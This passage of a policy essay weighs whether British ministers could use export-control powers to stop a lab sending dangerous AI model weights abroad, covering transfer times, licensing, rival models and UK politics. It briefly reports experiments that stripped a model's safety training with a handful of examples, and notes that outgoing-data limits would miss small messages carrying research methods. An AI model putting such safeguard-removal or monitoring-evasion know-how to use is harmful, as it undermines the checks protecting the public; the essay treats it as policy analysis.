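The lab could therefore send the whole model abroad in about 13 minutes. It would take about 27 minutes at two bytes per parameter, or a little over two hours at one byte per parameter over a connection a tenth as fast. Ministers needed two days to put the first Libyan banknote order into force, long enough for the lab to send its weights more than 200 times at the 13-minute rate.

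A terabyte is still large enough for the lab to notice. A terabyte of plain text is roughly a million books, far more than most customers will ever receive in answers from a model. If the lab limits how much data can leave the servers that hold its weights, a copy that size should set off an alarm. Officials outside the lab, if they monitored its traffic at all, would see only encrypted data from a company that moves large files every day. Ministers could make a limit on outgoing data a condition of any licence to send the weights abroad.

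Limits on transfer size would not protect research results. A 500-word message describing a better training method takes up about 3,000 bytes, while the weights are roughly 300 million times larger. The message also looks like the others the lab sends.

### What could an order realistically stop?

An order would work best against decisions that a company makes openly. If the lab planned to rent servers in Norway, give its weights to a foreign customer or publish them, managers would have to approve the plan and lawyers would ask whether it needed a licence. To go ahead without a required licence, several people would have to agree to commit a crime, and most companies would drop the idea.

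An order would be much less useful against a lone employee who wanted to take the weights, or against a foreign spy. They would already be breaking their contracts and probably other laws, so one more offence is unlikely to deter them. The order might still help indirectly if it led the lab to give fewer people access to the weights.

Research methods would be the hardest to contain. Dozens of people may know how the lab trains its models, and they talk to colleagues abroad every day. An order could stop the lab from formally handing over its research archive, and might make staff more careful, but it could not reliably keep a research method in the country for a year.

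Officials would also find it hard to judge which transfers to allow. In 437 of their 508 refusals of individual licences in 2025, they cited the risk that the item would reach the wrong user or be put to the wrong use. For a machine tool, they can assess that risk by asking whether the buyer has a factory that needs one. A similar check would be less useful for model weights, because a company can use them for the purpose it stated and also give a copy to somebody else.

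An order could do little about copies that the American parent already has. It would therefore be most useful just after a training run ends, when the only copy may still be in a British data centre. Ministers would have to learn about the danger at that point, without the lab finding out that an order was coming.

Ministers would probably hear about a dangerous model from the AI Security Institute. But the institute depends on companies' goodwill, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models. If a bad test result led straight to an export ban, other labs might stop offering their models for testing, and ministers could miss later warnings.

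Finally, the ECJU would have to process applications from the lab. In 2025 it took a median of 19 working days to process standard applications on its new system. It decided 53% within 20 working days, against a target of 70%. The lab might lose a month of training on its Norwegian servers while it waited. The ECJU can move faster when ministers care enough, as it does for exports to Ukraine, which it prioritises.

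### The case for an order

Nobody prominent appears to have argued publicly for a British export order on model weights, so the case for one has to be based on what people have said about related questions.

One argument for an order is that it would allow time for testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee was writing about domestic AI law, not export controls, but an emergency order would partly fill both gaps for up to a year. It could stop a lab from publishing its weights while testers worked out how dangerous they were, though it could not stop the lab from continuing its research in Britain.

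Another argument is that export controls bind the companies that matter most. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers cannot control weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The paper is about American law, but in Britain the obvious chokepoint is the few companies that might hold unpublished weights of a dangerous model. They have offices, directors and bank accounts in the country, and most would comply.

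Weights are also worth controlling because safeguards are easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples were enough, within minutes.

Gomes draws the opposite conclusion from this, because the researchers also broke the safeguards of a closed model through a service that let customers retrain it without seeing the weights. On that view, restricting weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. That is a good reason for ministers to examine retraining services as well. But a developer that discovers misuse of such a service can close the customer's account, while it cannot cut off someone who has already downloaded the weights.

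The last, practical argument is that ministers already have the Act, officials who run licensing and a maximum sentence that people take seriously. Bullock and colleagues made a similar point about American export rules. A new British law could do far more, but passing it would take months at best, while the lab needs 13 minutes to transfer the weights.

### The case against

**Rival models.** Gomes argues that one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain model weights, because people can copy them and developers elsewhere will produce their own. The example is DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite American limits on the chips it could buy. Restrictions fail to stop even some physical goods. By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. These arguments apply to restrictions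 in general. On Britain, the committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

This is a good objection to a broad, lasting control on British weights, but it is weaker in the emergency that section 6 seems designed for. If a model in London can do something dangerous that no public model can, it matters little that most other good models are American. As other developers caught up, both the objection and the case for letting the order expire would grow stronger.

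Gomes expects people who lose access to open models to turn to providers with less supervision. This claim is again general and concerns users, but developers could make a similar choice. A company deciding where to train its next model might prefer a country whose ministers could not ban the model's export at short notice. SIPRI similarly warns that controls on widely useful models would disrupt AI development and trade.

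An order would make it harder for the lab to leave with its existing weights, since moving them would need a licence, but it could not make the lab start its next project in Britain. A short order about one dangerous model would probably drive away few companies, especially if ministers revoked it once the danger had passed. Renewing it every December would probably drive away more. The United States also used its powers without notice in June 2026, so moving there would not remove the risk.

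Gomes also expects fewer people to go elsewhere when a restriction comes with a supervised alternative, such as a monitored cloud service, than when it doesn't. Article 6 of the sketched order offers roughly that kind of alternative by letting foreign customers keep using the model on the lab's servers.

The risk of retaliation is the objection that carries the most weight in British politics, although people have raised it about AI regulation and not about export orders. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that the country depends on American and Chinese models and that regulatory friction is already delaying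 them. It cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Since Britain has no law on frontier AI, other rules or commercial choices must explain the delays there.

An export order would place no conditions on models coming into Britain, so it would give American companies less reason to stay away than a testing law would. But if the order stopped the London lab from sending its weights to its American parent, the parent would lose a product it had paid for, and the US government might well take its side. Ministers could avoid that dispute by exempting transfers to the United States, but the order would then not cover the most likely transfer.

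**Open science.** Gomes summarises the general argument that openness speeds up research and stops a few companies from controlling the technology. British academics made a similar case against the original Export Control Bill. An order limited to unpublished weights would do little harm to most researchers. Extending it to training methods would affect people who had never seen a dangerous model, and would bring less benefit because ideas are so hard to contain. If ministers had to drop one part of the sketched order, they should probably drop article 5.

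### What is the government's policy on AI law?

The government wants international agreement first. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out principles for AI safety and answered MPs' questions (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked about companies that use AI to improve AI without people involved. Burnham read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent the day before. The institute wrote that companies "are now using AI to build their next models". It saw evidence that this was speeding up development but thought it highly uncertain how far it would go.

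Prime Minister Burnham's main proposal is the Manchester Compact, an AI safety agreement that Britain would pursue as G20 president in 2027. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Burnham wants common technical standards, transparency and independent verification. He has also kept open the option of introducing protections before the talks finish, so an emergency order remains possible, though he did not mention one.

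Two parliamentary committees and the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, have added to pressure for a domestic law. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill, mainly because of discrimination, loss of privacy and the difficulty people have in getting redress. In November Byrne's committee recommended new legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, said independent researchers should be able to test advanced models before release, including models whose weights anyone will be able to download. Metreweli contrasted worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year with the AI Security Institute's £80 million.

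The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test models. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law. He gave two main reasons. The first was that American and Chinese companies do most of the work at the frontier, so a British law would do little to slow it. The second, reported by Constantin, was that a law might mean that Britain "lost access to the frontier models", including those it needs to defend itself. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

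The fear of losing access has some basis. In September, MPs asked Burnham in the Commons about reports that Anthropic had withheld a model from the AI Security Institute. He replied that AI threatened national security but could also help protect it (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). On 12 October the AI minister told Parliament that the government had been working with the labs and the US government to keep the institute's access, and that the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

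The government has not ruled out legislation. Smith reports that in October it proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. The clause would apply to developers whose models are critical to essential services such as energy. This is hard to reconcile with Reynolds' view that no single country could pass a law on testing, unless ministers see a large difference between protecting a power station and regulating AI in general.

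### Would the business secretary sign?

No minister appears to have said publicly whether the government would use the Export Control Act to keep AI models in the country. Narayan's October statement lists plans for testing, cyber defence, responding to incidents involving AI agents, and checking companies' claims about their models, but not for export control. The nearest thing to an official view is a review of export controls and emerging technologies that the ECJU finished in 2025. The National Security Council agreed with the review's conclusion that the system is "agile and effective" at managing the risks, but HM Government's summary does not mention AI models. In a letter to Byrne in September, Narayan (2026) left all options open without committing to any, saying that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

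The decision would fall to Reynolds, whose first objection to an AI law applies even more strongly to an order, because an order would cover only what British people and companies send abroad. The second objection applies less, unless the order hurt an American company. An order also has advantages for a minister who dislikes regulation. It would create no new regulator, it could cover a single model, and ministers could revoke it within days.

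Ministers' past behaviour suggests they would be cautious about upsetting Washington. They controlled sodium thiopental only after checking that American patients would not suffer, and they responded to the Anthropic shutdown in June 2026 by asking for an exemption. If the London lab wanted to send weights to its American parent, ministers would probably first talk to the lab and the White House, and might never sign an order.

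Ministers would be more likely to act if a lab in Britain were about to publish the weights of a model that testers thought could help people make biological weapons. Nobody could undo the release, existing controls would probably not cover it, and the head of MI6 and a committee of MPs have both raised concerns about models of this kind. The US government would have little reason to object and might have asked for the order. The lab would have announced its plans or discussed them with testers, so ministers might get the few days' warning they need.
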